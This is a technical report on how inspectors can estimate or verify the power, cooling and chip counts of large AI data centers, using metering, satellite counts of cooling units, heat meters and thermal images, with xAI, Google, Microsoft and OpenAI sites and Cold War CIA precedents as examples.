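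The turbines' capacity grew quickly. Cleanview counted 59 turbines, with a capacity of about 1.3 GW, in images from mid-May. Pallone (2026), a letter to Elon Musk from the senior Democrat on the US House energy committee, cites the company's court filing for June, which lists at least 60 turbines and 1,445 MW. Scientific American gives about 1,775 MW for July. These figures are the most the turbines can supply. With a PUE of 1.2, Epoch AI's 946 MW of IT power implies a peak of about 1,135 MW for the whole facility, and a site with no grid connection needs spare turbines to cover repairs. To measure actual use, an inspector would have to meter the turbines' output or the lines to Memphis. Thermal images can help show which turbines are running.

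Batteries add to the metered grid power while they charge and reduce it while they discharge. SpaceXAI has agreed with its utilities to reduce its grid use when demand is high, and the Memphis Chamber says that the 150 MW of batteries installed at Colossus 1 by May 2025 were partly for those hours. The metered power could then fall by up to 150 MW while every chip kept working. Canary Media's *xAI has quietly built a massive battery at its Memphis data center* reports 720 Tesla Megapack units in a satellite image from July 2026, so the effect may now be several times larger. Over a month, the effect nearly cancels, leaving only the batteries' losses, because they can shift energy by hours but not by weeks.

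A second feed is easier to miss, because a different company may own the meter. Hardiman reported in *SpaceXAI asks for more power* that the company had asked the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal body that generates most of the region's power, to supply Colossus 2 directly. According to Voltgrid News, TVA's board approved a load of more than 100 MW on August 20, 2026, for a SpaceXAI affiliate, as a direct TVA customer. The city utility's meters won't measure that power. On November 29 Musk wrote that a 500-kilovolt link to TVA would add "almost a gigawatt", but TVA has not confirmed the size or a date.

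An inspector can meter a site's electricity at the building feeds or the UPS outputs. Turbines, site batteries and utility connections all lie upstream of those points, so the reading is the same whichever of them supplied the power. Adding up readings from each source would instead require the inspector to trust that the site had listed every source. The remaining risk is a cable that bypasses the meters, which only an on-site inspection can rule out.

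### What a record over weeks adds

A single power reading can't show whether chips are idle or missing. A record over several weeks helps because it is more likely to include some hours near full load. Chips can't exceed their power limit for long, so the highest sustained reading sets a minimum on the number of chips. Readings from idle hours show the site's minimum load, and the part of the load that varies with outdoor temperature is mostly cooling.

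A site's power record should show a step up when a new hall comes online. Epoch AI estimates that the IT power of Colossus 2 rose from 239 MW to 490 MW when the second cluster of 110,000 chips came online, and to 946 MW with 220,000 more. These figures are reconstructed from images and a stock-market filing, and the real increase would be spread over days or weeks as the operator switched on the racks. A meter on the IT supply should show a rise of about 2.1 to 2.3 kW for each declared chip. The inspector doesn't have to estimate the power used by lights, offices and older servers, because it isn't part of the rise. A rise of 150 MW where the declaration implies 251 MW would mean that 40% of the new chips were missing or mostly idle. Operators usually stress-test new servers, so the first weeks are a good time to measure.

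Downward steps are harder to interpret. Epoch AI lowered its estimate for Colossus 1 from 340 to 268 MW in September 2025, when the site was replacing its chillers with cooling towers, and raised it again in November. On a meter, a 72 MW drop would look like the removal of about 50,000 H100s. An operator that swapped old chips for new ones in the same week might produce no step.

### Who already holds the readings

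The utility knows the most about a connected site. In Memphis, both MLGW and TVA require an engineering study, at the customer's expense, before they connect any load of 5 MW or more. Their billing meters then record the electricity the site takes. Little of this information becomes public. MLGW published figures for xAI in May 2025 because of public interest in the turbines at the site, but they describe the supply MLGW had made available, not the energy xAI consumed. TVA's board did not disclose the terms of its August 2026 agreement. MLGW also said it has no authority over turbines or anything else behind the meter.

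The European Union has gone furthest in collecting data for individual sites. Its Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 and Delegated Regulation 2024/1364 require operators of data centers with at least 500 kW of installed IT power to report that power, their total energy use and the energy use of their IT equipment to a European database every year. These three numbers are very useful for checking a declaration because they can be used to calculate the average PUE and the average load relative to capacity. But the figures are self-reported and annual, and the public database shows only totals by country and for the EU. Data centers that serve defence and civil protection are exempt, although a state would be most likely to hide something there.

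US federal electricity statistics are organised around utilities and power plants. The Energy Information Administration collects each utility's annual sales by class of customer, so its figures don't show how much a single data center uses. Its inventory of generators covers grid-connected plants of 1 MW or more, so an isolated set of turbines may not appear in it. Texas's Senate Bill 6, passed in 2025, requires customers with new loads of 75 MW or more to tell their utility about backup generators on site and similar requests elsewhere in the state. The grid operator also receives this information.

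Outsiders learn little from existing reports. In a letter of July 28, 2026, Pallone, a senior member of Congress, had to ask SpaceXAI for the model, location and operating dates of each turbine, and wrote that residents' lawsuits had provided "some of the only transparency" about the sites. An agreement between states could not rely on these reports. It would need its own right to the utilities' billing data, along with meters on any on-site generation that the utilities' meters don't record.

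### Estimates without the operator's help

Air permits are a common starting point, because turbines emit nitrogen oxides and regulators list them by model. At Southaven, however, the permit did not match the turbines on site. Mississippi let the company run trailer-mounted turbines for up to a year without a permit, and in March 2026 it permitted a separate set of 41 permanent turbines with a capacity of about 1.2 GW. In mid-May, by Cleanview's count, none of the 41 was in place and 59 others were. The 59 happened to have roughly the same total capacity as the 41, so an estimate based on the permit would have been about right.

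Counting the turbines worked better. The groups that sued in April 2026 believed there were 33, and the state regulator then confirmed 46. Cleanview counted 59 in mid-May, close to the 57 that court documents give for May 9. Its capacity estimate was about 10% below the company's figure for June, when the site had a few more turbines. A count also goes out of date quickly. The number of turbines rose from 27 to 57 in under seven weeks.

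The turbine supplier's disclosures are another source of evidence. In September 2025, well before most of the capacity reached the site, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues used the investor reports of Solaris Energy Infrastructure, which rents out the turbines, to conclude that the company had committed about 1,140 MW to xAI.

Epoch AI compared three estimates of IT power at Colossus 2. SpaceX's filing implied 946 MW, the turbines could support about 900 MW, and the cooling equipment could support about 850 MW. Agreement within about 10% is encouraging, but Epoch AI already had the filing when it made the other two estimates, so the comparison is more a consistency check than a blind test.

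Estimates are much less precise when the only input is a site's capacity. Guidi, Dominici and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers*, multiplied the power capacity of 403 large US data centers by an assumed average load. A load of 58% of capacity gives 82 terawatt-hours a year, and loads of 48% and 70% give 68 and 99. That assumption alone could therefore shift the total by about a fifth in either direction. The error is probably larger for a single site, because differences between sites partly cancel out in a total of 403.

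Sensors near a power line could in principle measure the load directly. The magnetic field around a line is proportional to the current, and the voltage hardly varies, so the power can be calculated from the field. A site drawing 287 MW over one 161-kilovolt line would pull about 1,000 amperes. But the fields of the line's three conductors largely cancel, and the remainder falls with roughly the square of the distance, so a 5% error in the distance causes about a 10% error in the power. The measurement also doesn't show which customer the current serves, though this matters less on a private line such as the one from Southaven.

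### The Soviet enrichment plants

The CIA faced a very similar problem in the 1950s, when it wanted to know how much power reached Soviet uranium enrichment plants that no Westerner could visit. These plants enriched uranium for weapons by gaseous diffusion, which forces uranium gas through porous barriers many times, and the output of such a plant is proportional to the electricity it uses. Lowenhaupt's *The Decryption of a Picture* describes how his colleague Charles Reeves, who had once controlled the power flow of the Boston area, worked out how much power the plants received.

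In 1958 Reeves found a photograph in the Soviet magazine *Ogonëk* of a control room in Sverdlovsk. A diagram of the Urals power grid covered the wall, and censors had taped over the names and meters. Reeves recognised one panel as the Kama hydroelectric station from the way its transmission lines joined, and worked outwards from it. Symbols on two other panels matched the number of generators that British visitors had seen at two power plants in 1957. A Soviet anniversary book gave the length of a line from Nizhnyaya Tura "to Sverdlovsk" as 102 miles, but Reeves found that the point 102 miles along the railway was Verkh Neyvinsk, which had a diffusion plant. He drew on 103 Soviet publications, 11 reports from returned prisoners of war and about 25 local photographs.

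In April 1959 an analyst estimated that a Soviet plant was supplied with 1,000 MW, give or take 15%. A U-2 spy plane photographed the site that July, and a detailed study of the pictures indicated that his figure was about 10% too high. That study was also an estimate, and nobody compared his figure with a meter reading. He was less sure of the plutonium site at Kyshtym, which he estimated at 150 MW, give or take 30%, and clouds hid it from the U-2.

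Analysts with a figure for the power could not always tell who used it. In a later CIA study of satellite photographs, *Electric Power in the Ural Region, USSR*, analysts looked for new industries that could explain the area's large power supply, but the search "proved fruitless".

According to Bukharin's *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70*, US intelligence had reasonably accurate figures by 1965 for the electricity going into Soviet diffusion plants, but was very uncertain about the plants' efficiency and therefore about how much enriched uranium they made. Similarly, an inspector who knows a data center's power use but not its chip model would be uncertain about how much computing it can do.

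The analysts also missed the Soviet Union's move to gas centrifuges, a more efficient method. The Soviets had started a pilot centrifuge plant in 1957 at Verkh Neyvinsk, the site whose power supply Reeves estimated so well two years later. Bukharin reports that a full industrial plant was running there by 1964, the year US intelligence judged significant production by centrifuge unlikely. Podvig (2011), in *History of Highly Enriched Uranium Production in Russia*, writes that the changeover began in 1964 and ended in the early 1990s. US intelligence still treated Soviet work on centrifuges as speculative in its September 1969 estimate, according to the archive summary *Soviet Nuclear Program* (2023).

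## Estimating heat from the cooling equipment

An inspector who can't read a site's meters can still estimate its cooling capacity by counting the cooling units in satellite images. The units are large and usually stand outdoors, where they can release warm air or water vapour. Cooling capacity limits how many chips the site can run at once.

### What the equipment looks like from above

In modern AI servers, a liquid coolant flows through metal plates mounted on the chips, then transfers its heat to a separate loop of water. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes two common ways to remove heat from that water. Both use a chiller, which works like a refrigerator, moving heat from a cooler liquid to a warmer one. An air-cooled chiller blows outside air over its hot coils. A water-cooled chiller heats a second loop of water that runs to a cooling tower, where some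 of the water evaporates and cools the rest.

Some newer sites use dry coolers, whose fans blow air over finned pipes, as in a car radiator, without evaporating water. An air-cooled condenser looks much the same from above, but its pipes carry refrigerant or steam rather than water.

| Equipment | How the heat leaves | What an image shows |
|---|---|---|
| Air-cooled chiller | Air passes over refrigerant coils | Rows of container-like boxes with a grid of small fans on each |
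| Dry cooler or air-cooled condenser | Air passes over finned pipes | Long arrays of large fans |
| Cooling tower, fan on top | Water evaporates into an upward draught | Blocks with one or more very large fans |
| Cooling tower, fan at the side or bottom | The same, but the fan pushes the air in | A metal grid on top, with pipes beside it |
| Water-cooled chiller | Through a cooling tower | Usually nothing, because it stands indoors |

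The Federation of American Scientists finds that the small fans on chillers are distinct only in images sharper than 30 centimetres per pixel. Backup generators also stand in rows of boxes beside the halls, but they have no fans on top. One building can use several kinds of cooling equipment, as at Colossus 1 in Memphis, which has both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers. An analyst has to sort them before counting because a cooling tower fan and a chiller fan remove different amounts of heat.

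### From fans to megawatts

The heat that air-cooled equipment removes per second is the mass of air passing through it per second, multiplied by the air's specific heat and its rise in temperature. More fans move more air, so the number of fans is a reasonable proxy for cooling capacity. In *Quantifying the cooling demand of Manhattan using aerial images* (2025), Barth, Menberg and colleagues fitted a regression line to the specifications of 527 models of air-cooled chiller, which gives the expected rated capacity for any number of fans. Cooling towers are harder to estimate because their capacity depends on the air flow and the volume of wet packing inside, and neither is visible. An earlier study, *Estimating cooling capacities from aerial images using convolutional neural networks*, used the fan's diameter instead.

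Epoch AI applies the same idea to data centers. Its model uses the type of equipment, the number and diameter of the fans and the floor space of each unit, with separate regressions for chillers and towers, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of products. A formula then converts cooling capacity to IT power:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The cooling overhead, which accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting, is between 1 and the peak PUE. Even if a site's cooling capacity is known to be exactly 200 MW, a peak PUE of 1.2 means it could support anywhere from 167 to 200 MW of IT power.

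In an image of the first cluster at Colossus 2 from September 8, 2025, Epoch AI counted 121 air-cooled chillers, which it estimated could support 200 MW, or about 1.65 MW each. The cluster's 110,000 declared GB200 chips, used in the worked example, implied 239 MW, which would take about 145 such chillers. Epoch AI judged the equipment in an October image to be consistent with the chip count.

### Google's towers in Omaha

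The best published test is of a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska. Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers beside it, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Using its model, Epoch AI estimated their total cooling capacity at 210.5 MW, or about 15 MW per fan.

A permit document lists a nominal flow of 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By an industry convention, 3 gallons a minute correspond to one "cooling tower ton", or 4,396 watts of heat. The listed flow therefore corresponds to 48,160 tons, or 211.7 MW, and the two figures differ by only 0.6%.

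The agreement is impressive, but the permit figure is a flow of water, and converting it to heat assumes that the towers cool the water by 10 °F (5.6 °C). If they cooled it by 12 °F, the same flow would carry 254 MW. A cooling tower ton is also a quarter larger than an ordinary ton of refrigeration, because a tower behind a chiller must remove the heat from the chiller's compressor as well. If Google's towers serve chillers, the data halls could give off at most about 169 MW.

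The computers probably use much less. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) puts the site's three operating buildings at 237 MW of IT power, or 79 MW each. If that is right and the other buildings have similar towers, the cooling plant is more than twice as large as the computers need, even after allowing for the compressors. Google may want spare towers or room for hotter chips later, and Nebraska's humid summers make evaporation less effective. An inspector relying only on the towers would estimate the cooling capacity almost perfectly but expect at least twice as many chips as the site has.

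### How accurate the method is

Estimates based on product specifications can have large errors. A unit's true capacity can be anywhere from half to twice the figure from Epoch AI's model, depending on how the operator runs it, including the fan speed, according to TechSpot. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice. It found the true cooling capacity in two cases, and its estimates were nearly perfect in both. Where it had some other reference value, such as IT power calculated from the number of chips, its estimates were 77% to 118% of that value.

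The 77% to 118% range somewhat overstates the model's accuracy. The largest error was higher until Epoch AI tuned the model, using theoretical considerations and the same reference data. Some of the reference values are also estimates. Epoch AI's further analysis is the better guide to a new site. It suggests that an estimate of IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. For an estimate of 200 MW, that means a range of 143 to 280 MW.

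The Federation of American Scientists reports that Epoch AI's estimates for Colossus 1 ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, which is consistent with the published 300 MW. The range is so wide that this agreement is weak evidence of accuracy. In 2025 Epoch AI wrote that it could estimate capacity within "surprisingly narrow margins", which is fair for a method that starts from a photograph. It also used permits and hardware specifications. Even so, a small false declaration would go undetected if the estimate can be off by a factor of 1.4.

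Finding and counting the units adds less error. In an industrial area of Freiburg, Germany, a program trained on aerial images found 88% of an estimated 201 MW of chiller capacity, and 92% of its detections were correct. A person studying one known site should miss a smaller share of the capacity.

The error in capacity per unit is harder to reduce. Barth and colleagues estimated Manhattan's installed cooling capacity at 10.6 gigawatts, plus or minus 0.2, but that total covers many machines of different makes, whose errors partly cancel. A data center often has a hundred or more identical units, so if the regression overstates one by 30%, it overstates all of them by 30%, and counting more carefully doesn't help.

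### When the equipment is mistaken or missing

The method failed most clearly at Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin. Epoch AI applied its model for evaporative towers to the fans there and got 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. It later learned that the fans belonged to air-cooled condensers. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* (2026) estimates the first building's IT power at 369 MW, about a quarter of the original result.

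The mistake is easy to make from above because Microsoft's fans are about as large as those on Google's towers. Data Center Frontier's *Inside Microsoft's Global AI Infrastructure* describes 172 fans, each 20 feet (6.1 metres) across, that blow air over heat-exchanger fins along the outside of the building. The same amount of air removes much less heat when no water evaporates. A kilogram of dry air that warms by 10 °C carries off about 10 kilojoules, while a kilogram that enters a tower saturated with moisture at 25 °C and leaves saturated at 35 °C carries off about 50. If all 172 fans belong to the first building, each serves about 2 MW of IT power, compared with 15 MW of cooling capacity per fan in Omaha.

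The chillers are not visible. Microsoft describes them as the world's second-largest water-cooled chiller plant, running on a sealed loop, according to PPC Land's *Microsoft builds world's most powerful AI datacenter in Wisconsin*. An analyst might have expected cooling towers beside such a plant, since water-cooled chillers normally have them.

In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Microsoft's Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) still projected around a gigawatt for each building and warned that its Fairwater estimates were more speculative than others. The corrected figure of 369 MW of IT power implies about 440 MW for the whole building at a peak PUE of 1.2. Epoch AI now bases its Fairwater figures on satellite images, company disclosures, regulatory filings and information about chips, and no longer lists the cooling model among its methods for that site.

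The method doesn't work for standard Amazon buildings, which have no obvious cooling fans outside. Epoch AI notes that one can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips, Amazon's own AI processors, but doesn't cover these buildings in its cooling model. Uptime Institute describes one system that would leave little to see, in which walls of fans move heat from the server rooms directly to the outside air. Cooling of that general type works for racks of up to about 20 to 25 kW, while a GB200 rack draws at least 120 kW. Epoch AI therefore expects designs without visible cooling to become less viable as racks grow denser. Until then, an operator that uses many low-power racks can keep a large number of AI chips in a building with almost no outward sign of how much heat it produces.

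### Why capacity is a ceiling

Cooling capacity is the most heat a site can remove, so even a perfect estimate of it gives only an upper limit on the heat being removed. Operators install spare units so that a breakdown doesn't stop the computers. If a site has six chillers for every five it needs, the capacity calculated from a correct count overstates its peak heat by 20%. Operators also size the units for the hottest days of the year, so on most days there is more capacity than the computers can use. *Dynamic Stability Assessment of Grid-Connected Data Centers Powered by Small Modular Reactors* (2026) models a site where the number of active chillers rises and falls with the IT load, but an ordinary image shows all the chillers, whether or not they are running.

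Phased construction widens the gap. At Fairwater, the first building's cooling looked complete from above on September 26, 2025, but the building did not begin operating until April 16, 2026. For almost seven months, an estimate based on the equipment would have implied a full hall of chips. At the OpenAI Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas, the chillers for the first building were in place in late June 2025, about three months before the date Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) gives for the building's full operation.

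The ceiling is most useful for catching exaggerated claims. For example, 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reports that satellite images indicated only 350 MW of cooling capacity at Colossus 2 when Musk announced that the site had reached a gigawatt.

Temporary units can raise a data center's cooling limit within days. For the next stage of Colossus 2, Epoch AI expects about 1,390 MW of permanent cooling capacity and 1,500 MW of IT power, with mobile coolers making up the difference. Epoch AI's earlier cooling estimate was 850 MW, while the company's filing implied 946 MW. An inspector who treated that estimate as a hard limit would have rejected the filing because of an error well within the model's usual range.

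The heat that a dry cooler can remove also depends on the temperature of the water. It rises roughly in proportion to the gap between the water and air temperatures, so on a 30 °C day the same cooler can remove about twice as much heat from water arriving at 50 °C as from water arriving at 40 °C. At the start of 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that its next rack-scale systems would accept coolant at up to 45 °C, so that "no water chillers are necessary". Uptime Institute's *Next-gen GPUs may not need chillers* (2026) adds in its full title that data centers still do.

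An operator could replace old servers with ones that tolerate warmer water and run many more chips without visibly changing the cooling equipment. This is the most troublesome uncertainty for an inspector worried about under-declaration, because the model was fitted to products at their rated temperatures. The declaration should give the design temperatures of the water leaving the halls and returning to them.

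### Six estimates for Abilene

Epoch AI has compared more evidence for Abilene than for any other site. It collected six estimates of the facility power of each building, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, some from direct reports and others from its own cooling and chip models. It settled on 147 MW as the most trustworthy and consistent. The highest estimate is 29% above that figure and the lowest is 5% below it.

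The corresponding IT power is 103 MW per building. On September 10, 2026, Oracle, which owns the chips, told investors that six of the eight buildings, representing 618 MW, had been handed over to the customer. That also works out to exactly 103 MW per building, but it is weak confirmation because Crusoe, Oracle's business partner and the site's developer, had already reported the same figure. An inspector testing a declaration by these companies would have to set their numbers aside and see what the physical evidence supports.

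The chillers offer a small clue about the type of chip. Epoch AI notes in one entry for Abilene that the building design is the same but the chillers are slightly larger, which suggests the same number of servers with slightly more power in each. It takes this and the timing as a sign that the building holds Nvidia's B300 rather than the older B200.

The site's two substations give two more limits, since a substation can't deliver more power than its transformers can handle. Their capacities are 200 MW and 1 GW, which together come to 150 MW for each of the eight buildings, close to the 147 MW that Epoch AI chose. The capacities match the estimated load less well when taken separately. In September 2025, Epoch AI judged the 200 MW substation sufficient for the first two buildings, although its own figures put those buildings at 206 MW of IT power and nearly 300 MW in all. Either the buildings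 ran below their peak or the site's gas turbines supplied the rest. By January 2026 the larger substation was almost complete while only two buildings were running, so substation capacity would have overstated the site's load several times over.

Analysts can sometimes estimate a substation's capacity from its size. The Federation of American Scientists saw that a third substation at Colossus 1 was about as large as one for which the city utility had published a capacity of 150 MW, and inferred that it could supply the same amount. The utility's plan to add another 150 MW supported the inference. The method doesn't work where the transformers are indoors, as they often are in China and in hot countries such as the United Arab Emirates. Substation capacity also doesn't include power that a site generates for itself.

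Gas turbines can fill that gap if someone can tell which site they are for. Cleanview found about 1,180 MW of turbines on order that might be meant for Abilene, which would be 147.5 MW per building. But it linked them to Abilene partly because the total was close to the campus's planned 1.2 GW, so they can't also be evidence for that figure.

Backup generators are the easiest electrical equipment to count, and in the United States the air permit usually lists how many an operator plans and how much power each can produce. Operators often install enough to power the whole site at peak demand. The plans for one Amazon campus built for the AI company Anthropic include 238 diesel generators, according to Epoch AI. If each produced 2.5 MW, a common size, together they could supply about 600 MW. This estimate would be valuable evidence when no cooling equipment is visible on a company's buildings.

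Epoch AI warns, however, that backup capacity is sometimes much lower than peak power, and that this is increasingly true of the largest AI data centers. An operator may decide to let a training run stop during a power cut. Generator capacity is therefore not a reliable upper or lower bound on peak power, and a permit may describe a plan that the operator has since changed.

### Measuring the heat inside

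With access to the building, an inspector can replace the estimate with a measurement. All that is needed is the flow of water through the cooling loop and its temperature on the way into and out of the halls:

heat = mass of water per second × specific heat of water × temperature rise

Warming one kilogram of water by 1 °C takes about 4,186 joules. If the water warms by 10 °C, removing 1 MW of heat requires 1,000,000 ÷ (4,186 × 10), or about 24 kilograms of water a second. The 239 MW of IT power in the worked example would need about 5.7 tonnes a second. The conversion of Google's permit figure in Omaha uses the same formula, but with an assumed temperature change instead of a measured one.

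A heat meter consists of a flow sensor, a matched pair of thermometers and a calculator. The European standard for these meters, EN 1434, sets a maximum error for each part and adds them up. For a meter of the middle accuracy class, rated for temperature differences down to 3 °C and running near its full flow, the errors at a 10 °C rise are:

- flow sensor: 2.0%
- pair of thermometers: 1.4%
- calculator: 0.8%

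The total error at a 10 °C temperature rise is 4.2%, or about 10 MW for the example site. At a 5 °C rise it grows to 5.4%, because a fixed thermometer error matters more when the temperature difference is small. The best class of meter reduces the total at 10 °C to 3.2%. These figures are limits rather than typical errors. Estimates for a site with many separate loops are somewhat more accurate because the meters' errors partly cancel, unless they come from a shared calibration fault.

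An electricity meter is several times more accurate than a heat meter, with a worst-case error of about 0.8% at the grid connection. But equipment outside the halls doesn't heat the water that the heat meter measures, so the inspector doesn't need to assume a PUE. The heat meter also picks up heat from chips powered through a cable that bypasses the electricity meters. Heat well above the metered IT power, after allowing for lights and power supplies, suggests a source of electricity that the inspector hasn't found.

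A meter on the racks' own coolant loop reads low because only the parts with cold plates pass their heat directly to the liquid, while the other parts warm the air in the hall. Uptime Institute notes that air handlers usually transfer this heat to the building's chilled water, so a meter on the main water loop captures heat from both. Many rack loops also contain glycol, which carries less heat per litre than water, so a meter set for pure water would read a few percent too high there.

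About 10% of Fairwater's capacity consists of older or general-purpose servers cooled with outside air, according to Data Center Frontier, so most of their heat would not enter the water loop. This helps the inspector if the declaration covers only AI chips. But an operator could also hide the heat of undeclared chips by cooling them with outside air or by running a branch pipe around the meter. An inspector can check other pipes without cutting into them by using clamp-on ultrasonic sensors, which measure flow from outside the pipe but are usually less accurate than a meter built into the line.

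## Reading thermal images and signs of operation

Unlike a count of a site's cooling units, infrared images and a few signs in ordinary photographs can often show which of its machines are running. Estimating power use in megawatts from the same images is much harder, and the best-known recent attempt probably measured heat from roofs and car parks instead of waste heat.

### What a thermal camera records

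Every surface gives off infrared radiation, and gives off more as it warms. A thermal camera records radiance, the power that reaches it from one direction within a band of infrared wavelengths. To turn that into a temperature, an analyst needs the surface's emissivity, which is its radiation as a fraction of what a perfect emitter would give off at the same temperature. The full relation is:

measured radiance = τ × [ε × B(T) + (1 − ε) × S] + P

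B(T) is the radiance of a perfect emitter at the surface temperature T, and ε is the emissivity. S is the radiation from the sky that the surface reflects, τ is the share of radiation that gets through the air, and P is the radiation the air adds. The camera measures only the left-hand side. Analysts estimate τ, S and P from weather data and usually assume a value for ε.

Concrete, gravel and most paints have an emissivity of about 0.9. Bare metal can be below 0.2 and mostly reflects the cold sky, so a hot metal duct may look cool. Even on an ordinary roof, a 1% error in emissivity shifts the calculated temperature by up to about 0.7 °C.

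*Monitoring Large Enrichment Plants Using Thermal Imagery from Commercial Satellites* (Bernstein, 2001) is the closest precedent for a data center. Bernstein used images from the Landsat-5 satellite to study a gaseous diffusion plant in Portsmouth, Ohio, similar to the Soviet plants whose power supply the CIA had estimated. He had no measurement of the roofs' emissivity, so he assumed 0.9. He wrote that for regular monitoring, inspectors would have to measure each roof's emissivity once and then check that it had not changed by more than a few percent.

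### From temperature to heat flow

A surface temperature is not yet a heat flow. Heat leaves a data center partly through its roof and walls, but mostly in the air that the cooling equipment blows out. Each route has its own equation:

heat through the roof = A × [h × (T_roof − T_air) + R − G]

heat in the exhaust air = m × [c × (T_out − T_air) + L × w]

| Term | Meaning | Can an outsider know it? |
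|---|---|---|
| A | Roof area | Yes, from an ordinary image |
| T_roof | Roof temperature | Yes, within the emissivity error |
| T_air | Temperature of the surrounding air | Yes, from a weather station |
| h | Heat the air carries off per square metre and degree | Only roughly; it rises with the wind |
| R | Net infrared radiation from roof to sky, per square metre | Roughly, on a clear night |
| G | Sunlight the roof absorbs, per square metre | Roughly by day; zero at night |
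| m | Mass of air through the coolers per second | No; it depends on fan speed |
| T_out | Temperature of the exhaust air | Only indirectly, from grilles and fins |
| w | Water evaporated per kilogram of air | No |
| c, L | Specific heat of air, heat of evaporation of water | Yes, physical constants |

The roof equation has fewer unknowns, but it covers only a small part of the heat. Suppose a hall has a 5-hectare roof that is 5 °C warmer than the air and loses 15 watts per square metre for each degree of difference. The roof then loses under 4 MW, while the site's computers may draw 239 MW. Midday sun can add 20 MW to the same roof.

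Air carries most of the remaining heat. Arizona State University's *Turning down the heat from data centers* (2026) reports measurements around four data centers near Phoenix, from a 36 MW building to a 169 MW campus, where air-cooled equipment blew out air 14 to 25 °F (8 to 14 °C) warmer than its surroundings. At those temperature differences, removing 239 MW would take between 17 and 31 tonnes of air a second. A thermal camera can't see this flow, and it can hardly see the air at all, because clear air is nearly transparent at the wavelengths it uses. The exhaust temperature also doesn't follow the load closely. If the load halves and the operator halves the air flow to match, the exhaust stays just as warm.

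Evaporation hides more of the heat from thermal images. By the earlier figures, about four-fifths of the heat from a wet cooling tower leaves as water vapour and does not warm the air.

Wind, sun and season affect a roof's temperature about as much as the activity under it. Bernstein estimated that the machinery at Portsmouth warmed the roofs by 10–15 °C or more for most of the year. The sun could add another 10–15 °C, and a steady wind of 6.7 metres a second could take away about 15 °C. He calculated that the roofs would be 14 °C warmer than the air on a 4 °C day but only 6 °C warmer on a 35 °C day.

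Data centers would be even fainter. Bernstein assumed the plant's ceilings were at 60 °C inside, which would be too hot for a server hall. With the same type of roof, a hall at 30 °C would warm the roof's surface by roughly 6 °C on the cold day and not at all on the hot one. Liquid cooling weakens the roof signal further because pipes carry the heat outdoors. An analyst should look at the cooling equipment first and the roof second, preferably before dawn in winter.

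### Satellites, aircraft and drones

| Source of images | Pixel size | How often | Temperature precision | What it can separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MODIS, free satellite sensors | 1 km, or 500 m after processing | Daily | About 1 °C | A site from its district, at best |
| Landsat, free satellites | 100 m | Every 16 days per satellite | 0.5–1 °C after corrections | Large buildings |
| SatVu, commercial satellite | 3.5 m | To order, day or night | Not given with its examples | Rows of coolers, larger single units |
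| Aircraft with a handheld camera | Roughly 0.1–0.5 m | One flight at a time | About 2 °C | Single turbines and chillers |
| Drone | Roughly 0.1 m from 100 m up | One flight at a time | About 2 °C | Single turbines, chillers and fans |

The values for aircraft and drones are typical of small thermal cameras. Their lower absolute precision matters little when checking whether one unit is hotter than its neighbour. Bernstein relied on temperature differences for the same reason, comparing each building with the ground nearby and with the other buildings, which cancels most of the atmospheric error.

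*HeatMat* (2026), a study of heat in cities, gives Landsat's thermal pixel size as 100 metres and its revisit interval as 16 days. Two Landsat satellites now operate, so one passes over every eight days, but many of the images are unusable. Bernstein found about 200 images of Portsmouth taken over ten years. After rejecting those that were cloudy, corrupted or lacking an online preview, Bernstein had 50 left, or about one every ten weeks. Landsat also passes in mid-morning, when the sun is already heating the roof.

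As a rough rule, Bernstein wanted a target to cover ten pixels. At 100-metre resolution, that means a roof of 10 hectares, which few data halls have. At SatVu's 3.5-metre resolution, it means about 120 square metres, the size of a small group of chillers. One of the 5.5-metre fans in Omaha would cover about two SatVu pixels, enough to show up if it were much warmer than the fans beside it.

SatVu's *Unlocking the operational reality of industrial assets* (2025) shows what this resolution can do, though it is the company's own marketing. At the Al Zour oil refinery in Kuwait, an image from November 4, 2023 shows heat across the whole plant. One from November 17, the day after a fire, shows much less. By November 30 most units were warm again, but Unit 12 was not. The same kind of comparison could test a data center operator's claim that all halls are running. Availability is the weak point,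 because in December 2023 SatVu lost the satellite that took these images, and it gives no revisit time.

### The turbines in Memphis and Southaven

Thermal images have been most useful at xAI's sites, where the question was simply whether gas turbines were running, and running turbines are very hot. The turbines were supplying Colossus 1 in Memphis while it waited for a grid connection. On April 9, 2025, the Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal group opposed to the turbines, obtained aerial photographs of 35 of them. Days later the mayor, Paul Young, said that only 15 were running. The group commissioned a second flight with a thermal camera. According to the group's *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*, the images of April 24 showed 33 turbines operating.

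The thermal image refuted the mayor's claim in one pass. Photographs from the first flight could not have done so, since a turbine looks the same in a photograph whether it is on or off. The thermal image did not show how much electricity the turbines were producing, because exhaust stays at hundreds of degrees even when a turbine runs well below full output.

Southern Environmental Law Center's *Memphis health leaders grant air permit for xAI data center* (2025) reports that a July 1, 2025 satellite image showed at least 24 turbines still at the site. The county issued a permit for 15 the next day. The image was not thermal, so it showed that the extra turbines were there but not that they were burning gas. It was still a fair test of the Memphis Chamber's announcement, two months earlier, that temporary turbines would leave over the next two months.

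Floodlight, a nonprofit newsroom, used a drone at the power plant in Southaven, Mississippi, that feeds Colossus 2. Its *'A different set of rules'* reports that 15 of the 27 turbines there were running in late January 2026, none of them with a permit. Public records showed that 18 had run at some point since November. One image shows only the turbines running at that moment, and a site may rotate its machines, so the count can be lower than the number used over several months.

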